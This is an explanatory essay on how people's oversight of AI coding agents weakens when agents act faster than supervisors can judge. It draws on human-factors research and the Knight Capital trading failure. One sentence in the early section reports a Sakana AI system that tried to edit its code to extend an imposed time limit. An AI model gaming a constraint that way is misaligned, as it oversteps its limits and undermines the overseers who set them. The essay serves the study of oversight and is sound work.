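# How human oversight of AI agents degrades under time pressure and loss of planning

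## What a person supervising an AI agent has to do

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools that change files, accounts or other systems. The people who supervise it set its task, follow what it does, and stop or correct it when it goes wrong. They do this less well when the agent acts faster than they can read, and when they can no longer plan ahead. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have examined the same problem in radar rooms, cockpits and power plants since the 1940s.

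Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026). Companies that sell agents rely on it too. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would request permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh quote the announcement in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer for the research institute Data & Society, and argue that current products often don't give users the practical means to exercise that control.

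Unlike a chatbot, which mostly answers, an AI agent takes a goal in plain language, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan. Its user therefore hands over the choice of steps as well as the work. Passi and Singh call this delegating discretion, and it allows a kind of failure that was rare in older automation. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system for automating scientific research and put a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments.

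Software developers have gone furthest with this arrangement, and much of the recent evidence comes from them. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex explore a body of code, run commands and change many files from a single task description. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers used agents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

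In a hypothetical case, an engineer is supervising three coding agents at once. One is moving her company's customer database to a new system, another is fixing a bug in the payment page, and the third is writing tests. The first agent starts to delete the old customer table, which takes 20 seconds. The engineer needs 60 seconds to judge whether the deletion is safe, because she must check whether every record reached the new system and whether a usable backup exists.

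### Supervisory control and its five functions

The engineer is exercising what human-factors researchers call supervisory control, which means setting an automated system's task, watching it carry out the process, and stepping in when needed. The term is based on an analogy with managing staff, where a manager gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) set out the idea in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, after a two-day workshop of nine experts for the US National Research Council. They were thinking of aircraft, power plants, undersea vehicles and factory robots.

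Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish a broad sense of supervisory control from a strict one. In the broad sense, the computer may do no more than process data for the operator or translate a command into finer commands. In the strict sense, the computer registers what its last action did and acts again, with no more than a blanket authorisation from the person in charge. A coding agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries a different command meets the strict definition. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that because such a system is complex and acts partly on its own, its supervisor, however diligent, cannot be aware of every event in it at once.

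The supervisor's work falls into five functions.

| Function | Meaning in Sheridan and Hennessy | For the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop | Settling the order of the migration, and that the old table stays until she has checked the copy |
| Instructing | Programming the plan into the computer | Writing the prompt and setting the agent's permissions |
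| Monitoring | Watching normal operation and making small adjustments | Following the agent's commands and their results |
| Intervening | Breaking into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or act by hand | Interrupting the agent, correcting its instructions or finishing the migration herself |
| Learning | Gleaning from experience what will improve later planning | Noting that her next prompt must mention backups |

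The supervisor's tasks repeat in loops of different lengths. The supervisor watches the agent and makes adjustments at very short intervals. Less often, they intervene and then give new instructions. What they learn informs the next round of planning after a long delay. A fast agent speeds up the shortest loop, but the person still reads and thinks at the same speed in every loop.

Sheridan's short note *Automation* lists six functions because he counts diagnosing a problem separately from intervening in it. This distinction is useful here because the engineer needs only a second to press the interrupt key and spends nearly all of her 60 seconds on diagnosis.

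In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own tasks, then asked each to draw the process as a diagram. The resulting cycle has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets, in which developers turn guidance they keep repeating into reusable files. Waiting and reviewing are not separate stages in Sheridan's older scheme, which comes from power plants. The rest of that scheme fits software fairly well, but the researchers had shown it to participants before they drew anything, which may explain some of the resemblance.

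Baum and colleagues call monitoring the hardest of the five functions to perform well over time, because attention drifts and unusual events start to look familiar. They add a difficulty specific to agents. People use an agent to avoid attending to each step, so a supervisor who does attend to each step loses most of the benefit of using one.

### Four points at which a person can act

A user has four chances to intervene between when an agent proposes a plan and when it delivers a result, and the 20 seconds and the 60 seconds have different effects at each.

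With plan approval, a person accepts, changes or rejects the agent's proposed steps before it starts. There is no time limit, so the engineer can take her 60 seconds, or ten minutes, and remove the deletion from the list. But agents revise their plans when they run into errors, so the agent may still make a deletion that wasn't in the approved plan.

With per-action approval, the agent stops before a single action and a person allows or refuses it. The 20 seconds no longer matter, because the deletion cannot begin until the engineer answers. But each request that needs a proper answer takes her a minute, and the agent is idle while it waits.

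People who review an agent's code carefully may approve its actions carelessly. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, Wu and colleagues found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. An action can do harm without changing the code, as when an agent reads a file of passwords. The developers reported their own behavior, and the researchers did not design the sample to be representative, so the survey is better evidence that this gap exists than of its size among developers generally.

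Live monitoring means watching the agent work, with the power to interrupt it. In the example, even if the engineer notices the deletion the instant it starts, she reaches her verdict 40 seconds after the table is gone. She could interrupt first and think afterwards, and with a deletion she probably should, but a person who stops an agent at every step that might be dangerous is back to approving actions one by one.

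The last opportunity for oversight is after-the-fact review, in which a person checks what the agent did or produced once it has finished. There is again no time pressure, but the table is already gone, so the engineer depends on her backup. A reviewer also has to check the agent's steps as well as its result. Passi and Singh describe a computational biology lab where researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The correct procedure was to average the data for each fly and then across the group. The agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and by chance that fly's speeds were close enough to the group's that the answer seemed right. The researchers caught the error only when they went back through the steps.

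Reviewing the steps can be a lot of work. In another case that Passi and Singh recount, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words.

Before any of these openings, a person can also set standing rules for which kinds of action the agent may always take, may never take, or must ask about first. The engineer might forbid her agents to delete any table in the customer database. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing their agents this early, during configuration and planning, and continued through verification. Their practices were ad hoc and still changing.

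### Control, oversight and the conditions for both

Laws and standards call for "oversight" and "control" of AI, often using the words interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control happens before or while a system acts, as part of its day-to-day operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones. They call the two together supervision.

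On this division, plan approval and per-action approval are control, and after-the-fact review is oversight. Live monitoring is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood call it "active oversight" and grant that it prevents anything only when it triggers some control. So an engineer who watches the table disappear has overseen the deletion without controlling it. That case alone is reason to keep the distinction, because a company could truthfully report that a person watched every migration even if that person controlled none of them. Most writers use "oversight" more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

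Manheim and Homewood also doubt that a person can always watch a system as it works. Some systems run too fast, they argue, such as the fuel injection in a car engine, which engineers control entirely through limits set beforehand. They put AI-written changes to complex software in the same group, but because even the developers of such software often do not know what a change will do. They think a person can test these changes but cannot meaningfully oversee them as they happen. They base this on the nature of the work and offer no measurements, and the claim seems too strong for small changes to familiar code.

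What would a person need in order to supervise well? Passi and Singh list four conditions. Users need adequate knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. They need sufficient observation of what it is doing, including its intermediate steps and assumptions. They need meaningful control over it, for instance through limits on its tools and data. And they need to be able to intervene in time, before an error compounds. (Their "control" is thus narrower than Manheim and Homewood's, and covers only a user's power to direct the system.)

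The fourth condition depends on the other three. The engineer has an interrupt key, but it helps her only if she knows that this agent sometimes deletes a source before verifying the copy, and can see that it is about to do so. Passi and Singh find that builders provide plenty of confirmation prompts and pause buttons but much less help in understanding what the agent has done, partly because prompts are easier to build. Sheridan and Hennessy asked for that help in 1984. They wanted all the information a decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form, with alerts when something requires attention. The four conditions come from fieldwork and a reading of earlier research, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

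### Situation awareness and available time

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for much of what knowledge and observation are supposed to give a supervisor. It means knowing what is happening in a process, what that means, and what is likely to happen next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* recounts that Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1995 in terms of perception, comprehension and projection. The engineer perceives that the agent has issued a delete command, comprehends that the copy is missing some records, and projects that the next invoices will go out without those customers. A person reading a fast log of commands is roughly in the position of having perception without the other two.

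Available time is the time a person believes is left before an action is too late to matter. The idea comes from the work of the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who developed with David Woods an approach that studies how people and machines keep control as a single system. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues note in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* that Hollnagel meant his concepts as an alternative to situation awareness and similar terms, which he thought focused too much on processes inside one person's head. Available time and situation awareness therefore come from competing approaches, but they describe related parts of the problem an engineer faces when supervising an agent.

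The definition includes how much time a person believes she has, and that belief matters a good deal. Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012) write in *How to assess team performance in terms of control* that when time seems short, people look for less information, compare fewer options and predict less. Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues warn in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task* that misjudging the time can lead someone to choose an approach there isn't time for. If the engineer assumes that deleting a large table takes ten minutes, she will begin a careful check and lose the table a third of the way through it, while if she thinks she has five seconds, she will guess.

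Researchers explain the decline of supervision in three ways. In Hollnagel's model, people who feel short of time stop planning ahead and fall back on cruder control modes, his term for ways of choosing the next action. A second explanation, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation", is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only watch a machine lose the understanding and skill they need to take over from it. The third is that attention runs out, which limits a person's fan-out, the number of agents they can keep working effectively at once.

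## The view that control is lost when people can no longer plan ahead

Erik Hollnagel published the Contextual Control Model in 1993, revised it in 2002 and developed it further with David Woods in 2005. The model describes how people who run changing processes, such as aircraft and power plants, keep them on course. Control here means being able to choose the next action with its consequences in mind, so on this view people lose control when they can no longer plan. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues quote Hollnagel's summary that the "essence of control is planning".

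Hollnagel argued against models that describe an operator's work as a fixed sequence of steps, from noticing a signal to acting on it, because no fixed sequence can account for how operators vary what they do with the circumstances. So he separated competence from control. Competence covers the actions a person can carry out and the plans, procedures and rules of thumb that guide them. Control is how the person chooses among these at a given moment. When the agent speeds up, the engineer supervising the database migration still knows how to compare record counts and restore a backup, but she may no longer be able to use that knowledge in a sensible order.

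Hollnagel and Woods also treated the person and the machine as one system. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a short introduction to their field, defines a cognitive system as one that can control what it does, which includes most living things and some machines. An engineer and her agent together count as one such system. Whether the migration is under control depends on what the two of them can do together, so even an attentive engineer does not have control of it if she can't steer the agent.

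### The cycle of understanding, action and event

The model centers on a loop, which Woltjer and colleagues adapt to an airline cockpit. The crew acts on its understanding of the situation. The action and outside disturbances, such as a change of wind, together produce events that change the crew's understanding. Hollnagel took the loop from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who in 1976 described perception as a cycle in which people's expectations guide what they notice.

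In the migration, the engineer believes that the copy is complete and tells the agent to go on. Meanwhile, a salesperson adds a customer to the old system, which is a disturbance. The record counts no longer match, the log shows the mismatch, and the engineer revises her belief if she reads the log. This works as long as she completes this loop before the agent's next important step. If the agent moves faster, she makes decisions using information that is a step or two out of date.

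People can steer a process with feedback control, where they wait for a result and correct it, or with feedforward control, where they forecast the result and act before it happens. An engineer who sees the deletion in the log and hits the interrupt key is using feedback. One who expects the agent to tidy up after copying, and so tells it beforehand to leave the old table alone, is using feedforward. Feedback copes with surprises because it needs no forecast, but it always comes after the event, and a late correction does little good after a deletion. Feedforward is only as good as the forecast. People need both, but when time is short they mainly lose the ability to forecast, because reacting is quicker.

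Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund thought designers paid too much attention to feedback. In a paper in *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control* (ed. Johnson, 2002), they complained that designers usually responded to missed errors by adding more feedback at a higher rate, when they should first establish which feedback matters. The same complaint applies to a scrolling log of everything an agent does.

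They reasoned that people can in principle detect only what they know to be possible, and in practice mostly what they expect. A supervisor therefore needs a clear idea of how the process looks when it is going well, which they call its steady state. The designers of a power plant build that idea into its alarms and displays. A forest fire has no such displays, so commanders have to work out from experience what "under control" would mean. The paper describes a Swedish fire that spread so fast that commanders lost contact with their brigades. The firefighters carried on from their own local assumptions, and some found themselves surrounded by fire, though no one was seriously injured. A coding agent falls between the power plant and the fire. People designed the software it works on, but the agent may take a different route to the goal each time, so its supervisor has no fixed picture of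 normal progress.

### The four control modes

Hollnagel saw control as a matter of degree, from almost none to a great deal, and named four modes along that range. The table combines two versions of his criteria. Most of it comes from the 2005 version, which Woltjer and colleagues summarise, and the column on looking ahead comes from the 1993 definitions, which Feigh and colleagues reprint.

| Mode | Goals held | How far ahead the person looks | How the person chooses the next action | How the person judges the outcome | Available time |
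|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | To higher-level goals | From predictions | Elaborately | Abundant |
| Tactical | Several, within limits | Somewhat past present needs | From plans or experience | In detail | Adequate |
| Opportunistic | One or two, which compete | Hardly past the present | By habit or association | By concrete, immediate results | Just adequate |
| Scrambled | One | Not at all | At random | In a rudimentary way | Inadequate |

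Hollnagel describes a person in strategic control as "using a wider event horizon and looking ahead at higher level goals". The engineer is thinking about the migration, the invoices due at the end of the month and the company's duty to keep customer records. She predicts that any missing customer will be noticed when the invoices go out, so she has the agent keep the old table until then. She calls the migration a success only once the invoices are right.

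Under tactical control, a person looks past the immediate need, but only to what follows directly from it. The engineer has a checklist: copy, count, sample, delete. She keeps two or three aims in mind and takes each step because it is next on the list. She checks each result carefully against what she expects from the list, but she probably doesn't ask whether the list suits this particular database.

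In opportunistic control, the person picks the next action "from the current context alone, and mainly based on the salient features". A red error message catches the engineer's eye. The last message like it came from a permissions problem, so she grants the agent more permissions, sees the message disappear and moves on. Her two goals, clearing the error and finishing by noon, conflict. Stanton and colleagues point out that this mode isn't always a sign of failure, because people facing an unusual problem may work this way on purpose, trying things out to see what happens. They call this explorative control.

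In scrambled control, the next action is unpredictable or random. The engineer just wants the trouble to stop. She interrupts the agent, restarts it, types "undo" and closes the window, and none of these actions follows from the one before. She hardly checks whether any of them worked. Stanton and colleagues describe behaviour in this mode as impulsive or even panicky, and say that people make most of their errors in it.

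*A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (Lenat, Cheminat and colleagues, 2025) reprints another version of Hollnagel's table, which splits tactical control in two. In attended tactical control, people have limited but adequate time and think about the plan they are following. In unattended tactical control, they have more than adequate time, follow the plan without reflecting and judge the outcome imprecisely. This suggests that more time does not always mean better control. Unattended tactical control seems to describe someone approving a familiar request for the thirtieth time on a quiet afternoon.

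The two versions of the table also differ on opportunistic control. In the 2005 version the person has just enough time, while in the one that Lenat and colleagues reprint the time is short or inadequate. So it is unclear whether people drop into this mode when time is about to run out or when it already has.

In the summary by Lenat and colleagues, who study industrial welding, the control mode depends on perceived time and on how familiar the situation is. A skilled welder stays in tactical control when working on a known metal but needs strategic control, with fresh planning, for a new one. When a fast agent does something its supervisor didn't foresee, the situation is unfamiliar and calls for strategic thinking, but the agent's pace can leave her little time to do more than react.

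Hollnagel called strategic control the ideal to strive for. Feigh and colleagues argue instead that the best mode of control is the one that suits the time available, and that people who attempt a higher mode can perform worse.

### The time condition

The link between time and control can be written as a simple sum. A person can keep deliberate control of an action only if

time to evaluate + time to choose + time to perform ≤ available time.

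Evaluating means finding out what is happening and what it implies, choosing means settling on a response, and performing means carrying it out. Available time is what the person believes she has, so how it compares with the total time for these three steps affects how she behaves. Whether her action does any good depends on the real deadline.

Suppose the engineer spends 50 of her 60 seconds of judgement comparing the records and looking for a backup, and the other 10 choosing what to do. She then takes 1 more second to press the interrupt key. She needs 61 seconds in total, about three times the 20 seconds that the deletion takes.

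By the same calculation, she has less time to plan as the agent speeds up. If it takes an important step every ten minutes, a full check leaves her nearly nine minutes to think about invoices and next month, and she can work strategically. With a step every two minutes, she has 59 seconds to spare, enough to follow her checklist and look one step ahead. With a step every minute, she is a second short. She will probably stop looking for the backup and glance at the record counts instead, which is the start of opportunistic control. With a step every 20 seconds, the agent takes ten steps in 200 seconds, while she completes three full checks. If she still tries to check every step, she is close to scrambled control. These boundaries are only illustrative, since Hollnagel's tables describe time in words such as "adequate" and "abundant".

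Falling behind can cause people to fall further behind. As Stanton and colleagues explain, when someone in scrambled control takes a wrong action, the goal moves further away, real time passes and even less time seems to be left. The engineer who restores the wrong backup now has two problems to evaluate. A correct action brings the goal closer, so the person feels there is more time and control moves back up the scale.

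People can regain control by changing any term in the sum. The most direct way is to increase the available time, as airline crews did in a flight simulator study by Woltjer and colleagues. In one scenario, a Boeing 747 hit birds while climbing away from an abandoned landing. One engine failed, and two more surged and stalled until the pilots reduced their thrust. Several crews made time for themselves before trying to land again. One of them used it to run its procedures and assess the risks, and the researchers classed its second approach as mainly strategic. Another crew turned towards the runway early and had too little time to manage the engines, a shortage the researchers called self-created.

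An engineer can make time far more easily than a pilot, because an agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop. Before the migration starts, she can also write the query that compares the two sets of records, which shortens the evaluation. A standing rule against deleting tables would remove the choice of whether to delete them. Plan approval lets her evaluate and choose before the time pressure begins, but this helps only as long as the agent keeps to the plan.

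### Control on several layers at once

People pursue distant and immediate goals at the same time, so a single loop is too simple to describe most work. Hollnagel and Woods's Extended Control Model (2005) therefore has four loops running in parallel. Goals pass down from each loop to the one below, and results pass back up and may change the goals.

| Layer | What it covers | Flying an aircraft | Migrating the database |
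|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Setting and changing overall goals | Heading for a destination | Deciding that every customer must get the right invoice after the move |
| Monitoring | Planning, and checking that the plan still leads to the goal | Monitoring the flight path | Settling the order of steps and when the old table may go |
| Regulating | Carrying out the tasks in the plan | Reducing speed ahead | Having the records copied in batches and the counts compared |
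| Tracking | Moment-to-moment adjustment | Adjusting speed | Running each command |

A coding agent takes over tracking and much of regulating, roughly as an autopilot does, and leaves targeting and monitoring to the engineer. She can stop doing both without noticing, because a fast log keeps her attention on tracking, the lowest layer. She might read every command for half an hour and never ask whether the table should be removed at all.

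Woltjer and colleagues saw something like this in a second simulator scenario, in which an Airbus A330 left Amsterdam and developed engine trouble before lightning struck it. A storm was approaching Amsterdam and nearby airports had better weather, but Amsterdam was more convenient for other reasons. The crews that aviation experts rated highly for anticipation collected information about other airports early and landed in Brussels. Some lower-rated crews settled on Amsterdam quickly with little information. Others focused too long on the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the bad weather surprised them again.

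People can also get stuck in the upper layers. One 747 crew discussed its damaged engines at length without reaching a decision, until it had too little time left to act. The better crews moved between layers often, acting on their plans and using instrument readings to update them.

A person may be in different modes at different layers at the same time. The researchers classed one 747 crew's handling of its damaged engines as opportunistic, but they classed its planning of a second approach, during much of the same period, as tactical and moving towards strategic. An engineer could likewise be strategic about a migration while approving its individual commands out of habit. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed showed a similar split, reviewing code carefully but approving actions carelessly.

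Hollnagel and Woods thought it crucial to have several layers but did not insist on four. Woltjer and colleagues tried three and five before settling on four. The layers are best treated as a way for an analyst to sort what people do.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the automated router that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and gave a detailed account in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The router was a conventional program, but the people responsible for it had the same problem as the engineer, on a much larger scale.

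The fault involved an old function called Power Peg in the router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. The function relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag (a setting that switches a feature on) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and no one noticed.

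The first signs came well before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 automated e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The eighth server then began sending orders and, with no working counter, did not stop. In response to 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. The account that received these trades had a $2 million limit. If the positions built up evenly, the account passed that limit within the first second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

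Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. The account took in trades from several sources, so it was hard to tell quickly where these trades had come from.

Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The flag on incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and they began to fail as the eighth had. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident, and that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One of Knight's trading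 groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies when they passed set limits on profit and loss, but the router had no such control. In a settlement announced by the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Removing the new code looks like opportunistic control. The team acted on the most noticeable feature of the situation, which was that the trouble had started just after a change. Habit probably helped, since undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault. The control was not scrambled, because the team had a reason for what it did.

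One could also argue that the team had tactical control, because it seems to have followed an ordinary plan for a software fault, which is to find the cause, fix it and carry on. On this reading, the staff made the mistake that Feigh and colleagues warn of and worked in a higher mode than the time allowed. Tracing a fault takes a long evaluation, and each minute of it cost Knight about $10 million on average. Disconnecting the router needed almost no diagnosis. With a rule such as "disconnect if this account passes its limit", the staff would have needed to read only one number to evaluate the situation and choose a response.

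Lack of time cannot explain why no one read an e-mail and looked at a server in the hour and a half before the market opened, since the staff had many times longer than they needed. Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund's point about expectation fits this period better. Nobody expected trouble from a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier, and nobody had marked the messages as something to watch for.

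The same three researchers would also object to blaming the team for the failed repair. They argue that critics who fault operators for making a disaster worse are reasoning in hindsight and underrate how complicated the situation was. That seems fair here. Removing the new code was a sensible guess for anyone who did not know that Power Peg was still underneath it, and the SEC directed its findings at the firm's missing safeguards.

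### Whether the modes are causes or labels

If the repair at Knight had worked, the same people, acting for the same reasons and in the same hurry, would have looked like a team calmly undoing a bad change, and an analyst would probably have called them tactical. If the label depends on how things turned out, it cannot explain why they turned out that way.

Researchers who use the model have mostly assigned the modes afterwards. Two of the researchers on the cockpit study classed each crew's control from recordings and notes, judging how much time the crew thought it had, how it evaluated information and what it based its decisions on. They did not use the number of goals as a main criterion because they found it hard to measure. The judgement about time is the weak point, because the researchers inferred what the crew believed from what it did. If hurried behaviour is the evidence that a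 crew felt short of time, the same behaviour cannot also show that feeling short of time made the crew hurry.

Woltjer and colleagues partly answer this. Aviation experts had separately scored each crew on a list of expected actions, and crews in higher modes generally scored better, which shows that the classifications were not arbitrary. But the experts' list included items such as reviewing the options before landing, which is close to what the researchers counted as planning, so the two measures partly describe the same behaviour. The measures also sometimes disagreed. Three of the nine crews all scored 57% for handling the damaged engines, but the researchers classed one as opportunistic, one as tactical and one as mainly strategic. They presented no statistical test of the match because they did not think the two scales were comparable enough.

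Other methods have different weaknesses. Stanton and colleagues had a researcher watch video of teams running a simulated gas network and label their mode minute by minute, so each label described a short stretch of behaviour instead of a final result. A second researcher labelled three of the 24 tapes and largely agreed. This suggests that trained observers can apply the labels consistently, but not that the modes cause anything. Feigh and colleagues asked 16 students to rate their own mode after each task, but the ratings did not correlate with how the students had used the computer. A supervisor's clicks would therefore probably not reveal when she had stopped planning.

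Hollnagel might not have minded much, because he offered the model as a description of how people and machines perform together. A mode is then a pattern in what people do, and nobody needs to find it anywhere else. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that a mode can't explain the behaviour it describes. Saying that the engineer lost control because she slipped into opportunistic mode is like saying that a man can't sleep because he has insomnia.

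The explanation rests on three conditions: how much time people think they have, how familiar the situation is, and whether they made a plan beforehand. Researchers can change each of these and see how planning changes, without mentioning modes. The claim about time is the easiest to test, since an experimenter only has to shorten the deadline, as Feigh and colleagues did.

The labels can still help people who design tools for supervisors. Feigh and colleagues suggest that one display could put the most noticeable information in the centre for people working opportunistically, while letting those with more time explore. The centre of the engineer's display might show one line, "about to delete the customer table, 40 records not yet copied", with the full plan and the log one click away.

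## The view that watching automation makes people worse at controlling it

Hollnagel attributed the loss of control to how people choose what to do next, not to what they are able to do. A second explanation is that they lose the ability itself. On this view, an engineer who has watched agents migrate databases for a year has become worse at migrating databases. She also knows less about the current migration than if she were doing it by hand, so a judgement that would have taken her 60 seconds takes longer. Extra time would let her catch up on this migration, but an hour's pause would not restore a skill that took years to build.

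### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic statement of this view is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to watch the automation and to take over, or call someone who can, when it fails. The operator therefore has to make the hardest interventions with little practice.

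An operator who takes over a plant has to steady it by hand, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while novices overshot and swung around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. He then can't easily tell whether a bad reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction. He also usually takes over because something has gone wrong, when he needs more skill than average.

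The operator also has to diagnose the fault, which requires knowing how the process behaves. People recall such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and Bainbridge asks readers to think of a school subject they have ignored since the exam. The knowledge also develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators "riding on their skills", and that later generations would lack those skills. Software may be heading for the same split between engineers who spent ten years writing migrations by hand and graduates who have only ever asked agents for them.

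Her bleakest argument is about monitoring. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions as it makes them. The person can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make them, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to check them. Her point about speed applies fully to AI agents, but her point about judgement applies less, because a competent person would recognize many agent errors as soon as they saw them, such as deleting a table before the copy is complete.

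### Watching for rare events

In the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had strong reasons to stay alert, but they missed more of the signals on their screens the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on how teams such as tank crews stay alert.

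Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a simple substitute for a radar screen that Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, it skipped a step, and participants had to report it. Detection fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more gradually for the rest of a two-hour session. People who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely.

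Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do the job. But someone must then notice when the alarm stops working, which raises the same problem.

The laboratory evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 vigilance studies. Detection declined quickly, and the decline was practically complete after 35 minutes, but it was small for signals that people could detect without moving their eyes. He attributed the larger declines for moving signals partly to eye fatigue. He also found that none of the studies fully met his standards and that most gave participants very little practice.

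Both Teichner and the Academies' chapter report that the decline is often smaller in more complex tasks. In one series of experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Another experiment, with three displays, found a steeper decline than usual, so the effect of complexity is unsettled. An agent's log is complex to watch, and a supervisor may be as likely to miss a bad command in the first minute as in the fiftieth.

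Since the 1960s, researchers have also asked what exactly declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well she tells signals from everything else, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before she reports one. Researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′, from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose the engineer stops 80% of her agent's harmful commands and mistakenly stops 5% of its harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later she stops 65% of the harmful commands and 2% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of about 2.4. She can tell the two kinds apart almost as well as before, but she has become more reluctant to act, and 35% of the harmful commands get past her, up from 20%.

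In many vigilance studies, people report fewer signals over time because they adopt a stricter criterion, perhaps after learning how rare signals are. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, raises the possibility that people instead stop looking for a while. This also lowers the rates of both hits and false alarms, so it is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion. A break should help the engineer if she has stopped looking, but if she has correctly learned that 99 commands in 100 are harmless, she may keep letting doubtful ones through afterward.

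People also detect a smaller share of signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same, and when signals are rarer. So an agent probably becomes harder to watch as it speeds up and as it makes fewer mistakes.

### Taking over from a machine that has failed

The out-of-the-loop problem appears when a person who has been watching automation has to take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, helped people choose. They compared five levels of control, ranging from people deciding alone to the system deciding for them. In between, people could approve or veto the system's choices, much as users of AI agents do now. The system then failed, and people had to decide unaided.

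People with less control had poorer situation awareness, which went with slower decisions after the automation failed. Those under full automation still registered the basic facts but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports mixed evidence for keeping people partly involved. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a control task while a computer took over different parts of it, such as generating options, choosing among them or carrying out the choice. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the choice. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if they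 had not been carrying out the choices themselves. Coding agents also take over carrying out the choice. However, people had better situation awareness when the computer did the choosing, which the simple version of this view would not predict.

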